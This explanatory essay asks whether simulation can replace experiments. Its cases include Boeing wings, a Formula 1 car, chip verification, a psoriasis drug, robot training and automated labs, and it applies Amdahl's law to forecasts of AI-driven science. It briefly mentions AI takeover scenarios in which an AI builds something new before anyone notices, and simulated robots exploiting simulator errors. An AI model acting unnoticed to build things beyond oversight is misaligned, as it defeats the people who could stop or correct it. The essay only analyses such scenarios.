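Even with fewer wings to test, Boeing planned more than 15,000 hours of wind tunnel testing for the 787. In December 2013 it began low-speed tests of a 777X model more than four metres long, with the wing set for take-off and landing (Boeing). Simulations predict airflow less well in those conditions than in cruising flight. Engineers also use wind tunnels to test unfamiliar shapes. NASA and Boeing, for example, have been testing a model with longer, thinner wings, which could save fuel but bend more easily.

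Regulators require tests of the aircraft itself. Under US rules, a manufacturer can establish how a large airliner flies by testing it, or by "calculations based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing". Pilots have to stall a new type, in straight flight and in banked turns, and fly it very fast to check for flutter, a vibration that can tear a wing apart. The rules accept analysis alone as proof of structural strength only for kinds of structure where experience has shown it to be reliable. The 787 spent 20 months in flight tests before the Federal Aviation Administration certified it in August 2011.

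Ground tests of the 787 had already found a fault that Boeing's computer models missed. The 787 was the first large airliner with wings and a body made mostly of carbon-fibre composite. In May 2009 engineers bent the wings of a test airframe upwards, and layers of the composite separated where the wings join the body. Boeing postponed the first flight by about six months to strengthen the joint. The company had far more experience with aluminium, so its earlier results were a poorer guide to how far off its calculations for composite might be.

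A failed test can also provide the data that make a repeat test unnecessary. In 2006 an Airbus A380 wing broke at about 1.45 times the greatest load expected in service, just below the required 1.5. Airbus used the measurements to correct its calculations and reinforced the wing. European regulators accepted the corrected calculations, so Airbus didn't have to break another wing.

### A Formula 1 car

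In 2010 the new Virgin Racing team entered Formula 1 with a car that its designer, Nick Wirth, had developed using computational fluid dynamics (CFD) and no wind tunnel. Other teams always combined CFD with wind-tunnel data from scale models, according to RNZ's *Virgin Racing F1 launch their new car* (2010). Wirth had already succeeded with his approach in American sports-car racing.

The main reason was money. Motor Sport's *Who says F1 has tunnel vision?* gives the team's 2010 budget as 45 million euros, tiny compared with the leading teams' budgets. In *Virgin to rely on CFD again* (2010), team principal John Booth said one mid-season upgrade would have cost six to eight times as much with conventional methods. Autosport's *Newey doubts CFD-only designs* reports that Adrian Newey, Red Bull's chief technical officer, called CFD "a very powerful tool" but doubted that a team could do without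 a wind tunnel.

Virgin finished last in 2010 without scoring a point. Its best-known mistake, a fuel tank too small for the car to finish a race at full power, forced a redesign during the season but wasn't an error in simulating airflow. The car also retired from many races. In the first six races of 2011, the team never started higher than the tenth row of the grid (AIwire's *Virgin’s CFD Experiment Loses Momentum* (2011)). It then parted with Wirth and dropped the CFD-only approach. According to Motorsport Week's *Virgin gives up on all-CFD approach to F1* (2011), the team had hoped to reach the second round of qualifying regularly but was falling further behind Team Lotus, which had entered Formula 1 in the same year as Virgin.

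Symscape's *New Strategy = CFD + Wind Tunnel* blamed a lack of money rather than CFD. Symscape sells CFD software, so it had an interest in saying this, but later results give the claim some support. The team used a wind tunnel for its 2012 car and still scored no points until 2014. The other two teams that joined in 2010 had used wind tunnels, and they also scored no points in their first season.

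So we can't judge from this episode how accurate Wirth's simulations were, but it does illustrate how much accuracy racing demands. An airliner with one per cent more drag than predicted burns somewhat more fuel, but a racing car that is one per cent slower than predicted loses 0.9 seconds on a 90-second lap, which can mean many places on the grid. A racing car's exposed wheels also leave a churning wake that is hard to simulate. Formula 1 had banned most track testing during the season, so Virgin had few chances to find out where its predictions were wrong.

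### Computer chips

Chip designers have more accurate equations than the other fields in this section because they design chips to fit the simulation. A transistor in a digital circuit is either on or off, and engineers leave enough margin in voltage and timing that the physical details rarely matter. A program can then predict the circuit's behaviour by applying rules of logic, with almost no model error.

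Even so, few chips work first time. Siemens, which sells software for checking designs, surveys chip engineers every two years with the Wilson Research Group. Its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) found that only 14 per cent of projects achieved "first-silicon success", meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough for production. The figure had been about 30 per cent for most of the previous twenty years and 24 per cent in 2022, according to Siemens' *Part 12* (2022). *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that it had fallen to 5 per cent.

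The size of the fall is uncertain. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that the survey began recruiting participants differently in 2024, so earlier figures aren't directly comparable, although the 2024 report describes the older method. The fall from 14 to 5 per cent is a fairer comparison, but only 320 participants in 2026 worked on this kind of chip, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), so 5 per cent is about 16 people. Many of the participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are especially complicated.

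Chips often fail at the first attempt because customers change their minds about what the chip should do. Even an accurate simulation cannot check a design against requirements that have not yet been written. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, an executive at the design-software company Synopsys says that, according to the survey, 70 per cent of new versions are due to design errors caused by changes in the specification. He adds that some large chip makers plan for as many as four extra versions.

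Engineers also can't simulate every situation. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and checking a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium processor got roughly one in nine billion random divisions wrong, because five entries were missing from a table in its circuits. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. Engineers can now avoid some errors of this kind through formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to cover all of a circuit's possible inputs at once. Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that projects using such methods needed fewer new versions.

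Proofs are harder to construct for a whole chip running real software, and simulating one is slow. A program that simulates a large design at 1,000 clock cycles a second takes 23 days to simulate one second of a two-gigahertz chip's operation. Special machines called emulators might do it a thousand times faster, in about half an hour, but some faults appear only after days of normal use. According to Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, each part of a chip can pass its checks and the product can still fail when hardware, software and power management interact.

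Other failures come from physics that the logic simulation leaves out. Analogue circuits, which handle signals such as sound or radio, depend on exact voltages. In the 2022 survey, nearly half of the smaller designs needed a new version because of analogue problems. Faults in manufacturing yield and reliability also became more common in 2024.

Simulation has still replaced a great deal of physical testing in chip design. A modern processor has billions of transistors, and its design can have thousands of errors. Engineers could hardly manufacture a new version to find each one, because each version takes months and can cost tens of millions of dollars at the leading edge. Instead, they find nearly all the errors before manufacturing and the last few in a handful of manufactured versions. This checking takes about half of a project's time, so an AI that was much better at it could save a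 lot of time even if the simulation were no more accurate.

### A drug for psoriasis

Zasocitinib is a pill for psoriasis, a skin disease caused by an overactive immune system. It blocks TYK2, a protein that passes signals between immune cells. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger relied heavily on physical simulation to develop the drug, though much of the press calls it AI-designed, including BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* describes the project as the first large-scale use of the company's FEP+ program in drug discovery.

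FEP stands for free energy perturbation, a way of finding out which of two similar molecules binds more tightly to a protein. The program runs molecular dynamics on molecule A inside the protein, gradually changes A into B, and calculates the change in energy. It repeats the process with the molecule in water, then subtracts:

change in binding energy = (A → B in the protein) − (A → B in water)

If the result is negative, B binds more tightly. Because the two molecules are nearly the same, much of the model error cancels. In 2015 Lingle Wang, Robert Abel and colleagues tested the method on about 200 molecules and eight proteins, including TYK2. Its predictions were typically off by about 1 kcal/mol, which at room temperature is a fivefold error in how tightly a molecule binds.

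That is accurate enough to save a lot of chemistry. Suppose small changes to a molecule make no difference to its binding on average, but vary with a standard deviation of 1 kcal/mol, and the calculation's errors are just as large. If chemists calculate ten changes and make only the one that looks best, it will bind about six times more tightly than the original on average. If they calculate a hundred, the improvement is about twentyfold. (With perfect calculations, ten would be enough for about thirteenfold.)

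The team first targeted the part of TYK2 that carries out its chemical reaction. That region is nearly the same in three related proteins, so the chemists had to model all four to find a molecule that would block only TYK2, according to Extrapolations, a Schrödinger website. *Potent and selective TYK2-JH1 inhibitors highly efficacious in rodent model of psoriasis* (2022) reports animal tests of the resulting molecules. Zasocitinib came from later work on a different region, which regulates TYK2 and differs more among the four proteins.

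The chemists still made and tested real compounds, but far fewer than they considered. Projects using this approach generally score up to 100 billion molecules on computers and make hundreds, according to slides published by the National Academies. In another project, for a cancer drug, Schrödinger assessed 8.2 billion molecules and made 78 before choosing one.

The calculations predicted binding, but the developers relied on genetics and an earlier drug for evidence that blocking TYK2 would help patients. Geneticists had linked the protein to immune diseases, and Bristol Myers Squibb's deucravacitinib, which binds to the same region, had worked in trials. Takeda bought zasocitinib for $4 billion upfront and ran two trials with 1,801 patients in total. More than half of those who took the drug improved by at least 90 per cent, and about 30 per cent had completely clear skin (Fierce Biotech's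 *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*). In a separate trial with 606 participants, over 35 per cent of those taking zasocitinib had clear skin after 16 weeks, more than 2.5 times the rate for deucravacitinib, according to Takeda (2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has agreed to a priority review of the drug and aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027 (Takeda). By then nearly 3,000 people will have taken part in the main trials. Simulation helped chemists find a better molecule, perhaps sooner, but patients still had to take the drug for just as many months before doctors knew whether it worked.

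Regulators are more willing to replace animal tests. In December 2022 Congress removed the legal requirement to test new drugs on animals and allowed alternatives, including computer models. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal studies of drug safety the exception within three to five years, starting with antibodies. That December it proposed dropping six-month safety studies in monkeys for many antibody drugs. Some of the alternatives are themselves laboratory experiments, such as tests on human cells grown in small devices that imitate organs.

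In an older case, the FDA let a simulation replace animal trials entirely. In 2008 it allowed developers of automatic insulin pumps to test their control software on a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes, then go straight to small trials in people. Boris Kovatchev, Claudio Cobelli and colleagues had built the model, partly from detailed measurements of how 204 people absorbed and used the sugar in a meal. The model had to predict only how blood sugar responds to food and insulin, and the pump would keep measuring blood sugar and correcting the dose.

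### Robots that practise in simulation

A robot that learns to walk by trial and error may fall thousands of times, so researchers often train it in simulation. They know the equations for the motion of rigid limbs, but have only rough approximations for friction, worn gears and a foot landing on gravel. Robots trained in a single simulated world often learn to exploit its errors and then fail in the real one. Researchers can address this by randomising the simulated friction, weight, motor strength and delays, as OpenAI did with its robot hand.

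Take a wheeled robot that has to stop before it hits a wall. At speed v, with friction μ and gravity g, the shortest distance in which it can stop is

d = v²/(2μg)

A robot moving at two metres a second needs 26 centimetres to stop on a floor with friction of 0.8, and 51 centimetres on one with friction of 0.4. If it trains only on the first floor, it will brake too late on the second. If it trains on both, it will learn to brake 51 centimetres from a wall and stop safely on either floor. If the training also includes ice, with friction of 0.1, it will learn to brake two metres from every wall. Training on a wide range of friction protects against errors but makes the robot slow and cautious, unless it can sense the floor and adapt.

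The method now works very well for walking. In December 2025 Younggyo Seo, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues reported training a humanoid robot to walk in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. During training they randomised the simulated physics, put the robot on rough ground and pushed it, and the resulting controller worked on real robots. Walking suits the method because a robot can sense that it is tipping and correct its next step. Fingers handling cloth, cables or food are much harder to simulate, because success depends on how soft materials bend and stick.

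When a task leaves less room for error, researchers usually need real data as well. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann, Davide Scaramuzza and colleagues published results for Swift, a racing drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It learned to fly in simulation, but the team first flew it on the real track and used the measurements to correct the simulator. The drone was trained only for that track and, unlike the human pilots, couldn't recover from a crash. Waymo's driverless cars also combined simulated practice with extensive real driving.

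### What the cases have in common

Good equations weren't enough for engineers to skip the final test. Chip designers know the rules of logic exactly, but they still find mistakes in most first versions of their chips. Outside the nuclear weapons programme, everyone used simulation to eliminate some earlier tests but still tested the finished product. The weapons laboratories could give up the final test because they had already tested the same designs or closely related ones.

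Space agencies sometimes have to use a new system without a full test, with mixed results. In 2012 NASA lowered the Curiosity rover to the surface of Mars on cables from a hovering, rocket-powered platform. Engineers couldn't rehearse the whole landing in Earth's gravity and thick air, so they tested the parachute, radar and engines separately and simulated the rest. The landing worked the first time. In 2016 the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander swung under its parachute more violently than simulations had predicted. A sensor briefly reached its limit, and the computer calculated that the lander was already below ground level, so it released the parachute too early and the lander crashed.

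Of these examples, Curiosity best supports the strong claim, because it shows that a complicated new machine can work on the first attempt. But NASA's engineers had tested its parts extensively and had data from earlier Mars landings. An AI that ordered a protein machine by mail would have no comparable data for many of the machine's parts unless somebody had already tested them.

| Case | Were the equations known? | Past data for checking | Tests dropped | Tests still run |
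|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons | Mostly | 1,054 explosive tests | All explosive tests since 1992 | More than 1,000 non-explosive tests a year |
| Boeing wings | Yes, but Boeing solves approximate versions | Decades of tunnel and flight data | About 80 per cent or more of wing designs in tunnels | Fewer tunnel models, strength tests, flight tests |
| Virgin's 2010 car | Yes, but solved approximately | Wirth's sports cars, little on Formula 1 | All wind-tunnel tests | Limited track tests and races |
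| Digital chips | Yes, for the logic | Earlier chips and manufacturers' measurements | Most prototypes | Usually two or more manufactured versions |
| Zasocitinib | Approximately for binding, no for the disease | Protein structures, measured binding, a similar drug | Making and testing most candidate molecules | Laboratory and animal tests, trials with nearly 3,000 people |
| Walking robots | Yes for limbs, roughly for contact | Measurements of the robot's parts | Most practice on the real robot | Trials of the trained robot |

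## How far could an AI get by running fewer, better or faster experiments?

An AI that can't simulate everything might still need far fewer experiments than people do, and finish them sooner. The page *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* defends this weaker claim on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It accepts that minds thinking a thousand times faster than ours might not produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would sometimes have to wait for results. But it argues that better thinking would also reduce the waiting, which would weaken Kelly's objection to "thinkism".

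### Amdahl's law

The page illustrates the problem with a shopping trip. Someone spends two hours riding a horse to the shop and back, and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 0.2 hours, so the whole trip takes 1.2 hours instead of 3. This makes the trip 2.5 times faster, and even an infinitely fast car would make it only 3 times faster.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the same argument about parallel computers in 1967. Suppose a project takes a time T, and somebody speeds up a share p of it by a factor s. The rest still takes (1 − p)T, and the accelerated part now takes pT/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

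speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

For the shopping trip, p is 2/3 and s is 10. If a research project spends 30 per cent of its time waiting for experiments, p is 0.7. The project can't speed up by more than a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, however fast the thinking gets.

The formula assumes that the waiting stays the same, and the page's main point is that it wouldn't. This table shows the total speed-up if everything except the waiting goes a thousand times faster:

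| Share of time spent waiting at first | Waiting unchanged | Waiting cut to a tenth | Waiting cut to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 times | 92 times | 530 times |
| 30% | 3.3 times | 33 times | 270 times |
| 70% | 1.4 times | 14 times | 140 times |

An AI could cut the waiting time to a hundredth by running a tenth as many tests in sequence and making each one a tenth as long. So the disagreement is mostly about how far an AI could reduce the number of sequential tests and the length of each.

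### Getting more out of old data

Sometimes existing observations are enough to answer a question. The page's example is general relativity, which scientists waited eight years to test on new data by measuring how starlight bent around the Sun during the eclipse of 1919. According to the page, this wait delayed nothing, because the theory was already clearly correct. It explained why Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).

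The history supports the page's argument more strongly than the page's own account does. The eight years began in 1911, when Einstein's theory was still incomplete and he predicted half the correct bending of starlight. A German expedition set out to measure the bending in Crimea in August 1914, but the First World War stopped the expedition. Einstein finished the theory in 1915 and corrected his prediction before anyone had measured the effect.

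But astronomers had needed a very long time to collect the data on Mercury. Urbain Le Verrier identified the discrepancy in 1859 using observations going back to 1697. A superintelligence in 1700 could perhaps have thought of general relativity, but it couldn't have checked the theory against Mercury's orbit without better data. Another test suggested on the page uses clocks on satellites and would take less than a day, but only a civilisation that already has satellites could run it.

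AI systems have begun to find overlooked results of this kind. *90+ агентов Claude Opus 5.5 за три дня помогли найти два магнитных* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a three-day search by more than 90 AI agents for materials that could store data. The material had to separate electrons by spin, the property that makes each one act like a tiny magnet, without being magnetic overall. One of the agents' two candidates was a compound of potassium, vanadium, chromium and cyanide that chemists first made in 1999. A 2008 study on another subject had recorded the separation by spin without drawing attention to it.

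That probably saved many experiments, but chemists still have to make the compound again and measure it. Nobody has measured the size of the effect, and the only real sample, a powder from 1999, had water in its pores. Two versions of DFT give different results on whether the water matters. The faster version predicts that the water would shrink one of the useful energy ranges by more than half.

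Thinking alone has achieved less on some harder problems. Fernholz's *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* reports that the start-up Discovered Materials gave AI agents internet access and several days to work on each of five open questions, but the agents made little progress. Newer models might do better, and the result doesn't show whether the agents lacked data or ideas.

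### Choosing better tests

*If Anyone Builds It* also suggests running complicated tests whose results are hard to interpret, since a fast thinker could interpret them quickly. Suppose one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium. A chemist can give each compound a different ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If only mixtures 2, 5 and 9 kill the bacterium, the compound is number 0100100010. This takes ten tests, all run at the same time, instead of 1,024. The method fails if two compounds work or if the compounds react with each other, so the chemist has to know something about them first.

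Another suggestion is to replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If a quick test gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, the majority answer from 25 such tests is right about 98 per cent of the time. But this works only if the tests' errors are independent. If a drug works in mice but not in people, 25 tests on mice will all give the same wrong answer.

Doctors have learned that quick tests can mislead them even when the tests look reasonable. In the 1980s they gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. After about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. Judging the drugs by whether they made heartbeats more regular was quick, but it led doctors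 to the wrong conclusion about survival. A better reasoner might have been more suspicious of that test, but would still have needed data on deaths to be sure.

A more ambitious example on the page is a hypothetical bacterium that makes all the drugs an AI would study and responds to radio signals. It could save a lot of laboratory work, but biologists would first have to run experiments to develop it.

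### Building for several possibilities

An AI could also skip a test by building something that works whatever the result would have been. According to the page, the first GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that allowed for relativity and one that didn't. Neil Ashby, a physicist who worked on relativity in GPS, gave a somewhat different account in 2003. A test satellite launched in June 1977 carried a clock with a correction that controllers could switch on from the ground. Relativity predicted that the clock would gain about 39 microseconds a day, enough to put distance measurements off by more than 11 kilometres after one day. Controllers left the correction off for about 20 days, found that the clock's rate agreed with the prediction to within 1 per cent, and switched it on.

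The engineers still ran the test, but they did it in the finished satellite, where it no longer delayed the launch. An AI could often save time this way. The satellite was an easy case, though, because there was only one question, with two possible answers. Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and a design can cover them all only if it can deal with each question separately. Engineers could do this in a satellite by fitting ten switches, but a doctor can't safely give a patient ten treatments for ten theories of ageing.

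People run fewer full-scale trials when each one is very expensive, as with space probes, another of the page's examples. Engineers partly make up for this by testing the parts on Earth, as they did for the Curiosity rover.

### How much faster could experiments run?

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) argues that people are probably nowhere near the limit on how fast they can run experiments. Companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, but not that nature is too slow. The essay argues that it would be an odd coincidence if research had run out of affordable scientists and reached the maximum speed of experiments at the same moment. More scientists, or an AI, would presumably find faster methods.

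This is a good argument that experiments could go faster, but it doesn't establish how much faster. It would still be correct if scientists could only double the speed of every experiment before hitting a physical limit. Loosemore and Goertzel discuss AIs up to a thousand times as capable as a person, and suggest that such an AI might produce a thousand years of science in one year. They concede that this assumes the speed of experiments does not become a significant factor. Companies' complaints are also weak evidence. A company with slow experiments gains less from each extra scientist, so it hires fewer of them, and slow experiments can limit its research without anyone complaining about their speed.

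The Human Genome Project, which If Anyone Builds It uses as an example of people removing bottlenecks, is better evidence of large gains. Its planners expected to spend 15 years and $3 billion reading the DNA of a human being. They finished in 2003, two years early and $300 million under budget. Finishing a 15-year project in 13 years is a speed-up of only 1.15, but the pace changed enormously along the way. From early 1999 to the middle of 2000, the share of the genome in the draft rose from less than 10 per cent to more than 90 per cent. (The page puts most of the work in the last two years, which is slightly too late.)

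The Human Genome Project took 13 years, but by 2022 a team led from Stanford had read a patient's genome in just over five hours. That is more than 20,000 times faster, although the team had the earlier genome as a guide. So some experiments can be sped up a thousandfold. DNA sequencing is unusually well suited to this, because a machine can read millions of fragments at once and none of them has to grow or age first. Even so, engineers needed about two decades and many experiments of their own to make it this fast. Finding out what the genes do has gone much more slowly, because it usually requires living cells or patients.

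### Automated laboratories

The clearest recent test of an AI that chooses its own experiments comes from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected the language model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper recipe for making a fluorescent protein with cell contents rather than living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best one cut the cost by 40 per cent, from $698 to $422 per gram.

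People did a lot of the work, including choosing the problem, writing the robots' procedures, and preparing and loading the chemicals. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when they gave GPT-5 internet access and a paper on the previous record. They also improved the DNA and the cell extract in that round, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory held the previous record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*).

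GPT-5 showed it could reason from existing knowledge. Before it had access to Jewett's paper, it suggested replacing some expensive ingredients with simpler ones, the same change that had made Jewett's recipe cheap. But the project doesn't show that an AI needs fewer experiments. Jewett's group had tested 1,231 mixtures, and GPT-5 used about 24 times as many. In the early rounds, Smith and colleagues had another language model grade the proposed experiments, but the best recipes came from both high-graded and low-graded designs.

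The result may not carry over to other proteins either. When the team tried one of the new recipes on twelve others, a standard laboratory test detected only six. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the improvement still has to be shown on other proteins and that the laboratory needed experienced operators.

Two projects by the chemistry company Molecule.one show a similar division of labour. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes an attempt to improve a common reaction in drug chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the reaction and suggested adding a mild oxidant, and Molecule.one's own AI, Maria, ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. The average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent. People wrote the prompts, approved and corrected the experiments, and repeated some of the reactions by hand. The yield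 improved in 11 of the 14 combinations they tried.

In October 2026 Molecule.one and Google looked for a new reaction that would remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join the pieces on either side. According to РБК-Україна's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, their system planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, but the whole project took about a month. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that the first round went wrong because nearly all 384 experiments contained two ingredients that neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed were incompatible. One experiment that left out one of the two worked. The team replaced that ingredient, and 37 of the next 96 attempts succeeded.

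In this case, an AI would have helped much more by thinking better than by thinking faster. Planning the experiments instantly would have saved half an hour out of a month, while spotting the incompatibility in advance could have saved most of a round of experiments.

Setting up the robots can also take a long time. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab, robots let researchers run 5 to 10 times as many experiments as they could by hand, according to AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL*. But scientists and engineers may need weeks to turn an idea into instructions for the robot. The laboratory built an AI called AutoLabs to write these instructions. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* says that the robot could fully carry out two of the five test experiments.

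Several companies are building laboratories to discover materials. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that Radical AI in New York can make and examine more than 25 alloys a day. Its competitors include Lila Sciences and Periodic Labs, which prominent AI researchers founded in 2025. In December 2026 Amazon said it would spend up to $100 million on Lila's laboratories to look for better cooling for data centres and cleaner aviation fuel, among other things (Reuters, *Amazon taps AI startup Lila Sciences to find new materials*). A trial had impressed Amazon's staff, but a large contract is weak evidence of how many experiments Lila's AI saves.

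Google DeepMind has set a higher target for a laboratory it plans in Britain, which would make and examine hundreds of materials a day with human researchers supervising (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security*). In February 2026 the British government still expected the laboratory to open that year, according to EFE's *Google DeepMind abrirá en Reino Unido su primer laboratorio de IA*.

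An earlier project shows why the number of materials made per day can be misleading. Radical AI's chief science officer, Gerbrand Ceder, previously helped lead the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In 2023 its scientists reported that robots had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 targets. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and other chemists re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that none of the materials was new. They found that the A-Lab's software had often misread the X-ray patterns used to identify crystals. In many cases, calculations had predicted a crystal with two metals in separate, regular positions, but the robots had probably made a known compound with the metals mixed at random. Ceder accepted that a person could have analysed the samples better, but he defended the A-Lab as a demonstration of what automation could do.

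The other material proposed by the 90 AI agents could have the same problem. It is an oxide in which manganese and iron atoms have to alternate like the squares of a chessboard. The pattern breaks down at about 680 degrees Celsius, but chemists normally need 900 to 1,300 degrees to make such oxides.

### Growth, ageing and wear

In the Ginkgo project, each mixture usually needed 20 hours to produce protein. Six rounds of 20 hours come to five days, less than 3 per cent of the project's six months. If everything else had taken no time, the project would have gone about 36 times faster. Some mixtures were shaken and given only six hours. If all of them had been, the limit would be about 120 times. This supports Loosemore and Goertzel's view that research is far from its maximum speed, although 120 times is still well short of a thousand.

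Experiments on living things are harder to speed up. Yeast cells divide about every 90 minutes in good conditions, while human cells in a dish typically take about a day. The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes an automated laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that produced 1,933 hypotheses about yeast. Robots tested some of them by adding amino acids to stressed cells, but then had to measure the cells' growth over time. More robots could test more hypotheses at once, but the yeast would not grow any faster.

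Engineers can often speed up wear. If people open a car door ten times a day for 15 years, it opens about 55,000 times. A machine that opens it every five seconds does this in just over three days, which is about 1,700 times faster. The machine doesn't reproduce 15 years of rust, so rust needs a separate test.

Heat speeds up many kinds of chemical ageing, following the same exponential formula as reaction rates. If the ageing reaction has an energy barrier of 16 kcal/mol, it runs about 92 times faster at 85°C than at 25°C, so 40 days in an oven can stand in for ten years on a shelf. But if the barrier is 14 kcal/mol, the same 40 days represent less than six years. The heat may also cause damage that would never happen at room temperature. An AI that could calculate the barrier accurately would learn much more from such tests, which is one way better simulation and faster experiments help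 each other.

An AI could speed up a clinical trial only so far, because researchers have to wait to see how people respond. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the US regulator didn't authorise it until December. Even that was very fast, since new vaccines had usually taken years. It helped that researchers already had experience with similar viruses and that governments paid for factories and trials to go ahead in parallel. An AI could have shortened the process further by recruiting more of the volunteers sooner, so that enough of them caught the virus earlier to compare the vaccine with the placebo. But the two doses were four weeks apart, and the regulator wanted at least half of the volunteers followed for two months after the second dose, in case side effects appeared late.

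## What does the need for experiments change in forecasts of AI progress and AI risk?

The best-known forecasts of AI-driven science assume that simulation won't replace experiments. They disagree about how much waiting for experimental results will slow progress, so their predictions range from a century of progress in a decade to changes spread over many decades. Some stories about AI takeover depend much more on simulation, because the AI in them has to build something new on the first attempt, before anyone notices.

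### A century of biology in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they could make as much progress in biology in 5 to 10 years as would otherwise take 50 to 100.

He doesn't expect more, because he agrees with Kelly that living cells and animals limit the speed of many experiments. He thinks of the AI as a "virtual biologist" that runs laboratories, either by controlling robots or by telling people what to do. He treats simulation only as an optimistic extra that might predict a drug's effects on people well enough to reduce the number of clinical trials.

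Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10, which is at least as fast. He objects to the one-year timescale because researchers have to build equipment, wait for results and try again, and this takes a minimum amount of time however clever they are. They could still do an enormous amount in parallel during that time.

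His main evidence for a tenfold speed-up is that about one major discovery a year drives perhaps half of all progress in biology, and that scientists could have made many of these discoveries sooner. He cites CRISPR, a bacterial immune system known since the 1980s, which took another 25 years to become a gene-editing tool. The example is weaker than it sounds, because a superintelligence in 1987 would have lacked most of the data biologists used to work out what CRISPR does. That year, Japanese researchers found strange repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA, but nobody knew their function. Biologists had to collect the DNA of many more bacteria and viruses before they could guess that the repeats were part of an immune system, which they confirmed by experiment only in 2007. The editing tool followed in 2012, and a superintelligence might have saved some of those last five years.

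Amodei also expects shorter clinical trials, because drugs designed by AI should work better. Statistically, he is partly right. To detect a drug's benefit reliably, a trial needs roughly 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the average benefit divided by the normal variation between patients. That is about 400 patients per group for a weak drug (d = 0.2), but only 16 for a very good one (d = 1). But trials are also used to find side effects, and for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one that affects one patient in a thousand, about 3,000 people have to take the drug, however well it works.

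Amodei thinks regulators could arguably have approved the Covid-19 vaccines in about two months, though the US regulator wanted about two months of follow-up after the second dose alone. Confirming that a treatment slows ageing would take much longer. He concedes that AI might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years his forecast covers without anyone knowing it yet.

### How much thinking can replace an experiment?

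MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the forecast to technology as a whole. They think that once AI matches human researchers, a century of progress in a decade, or far more, is "more likely than not". They use a standard economic model,

growth rate of technology = αS^λ/A^β

where A is the level of technology, S is the amount of research effort and α is a constant. They set λ to 0.75, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work, and β to 2.4, because ideas get harder to find. In this model, a century in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years, which they round up to 1,000. They then allow another factor of ten for the limits set by experiments and equipment, which makes 10,000. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold, a thousand times more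 than they need.

That looks like a very comfortable margin, but it depends on how thinking and experiments combine. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the formula

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

where C is thinking and P is physical work and equipment. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of research spending. In this formula, more thinking can always make up for missing experiments. A team with a thousandth of the laboratory capacity could do as much research by thinking about 19 times as much. If thinking grows ten-million-fold while the laboratories stay the same, research effort grows about 79,000-fold. Under Amdahl's law, with 30 per cent of the time spent waiting for experiments, the same increase speeds up research by a factor of only 3.3.

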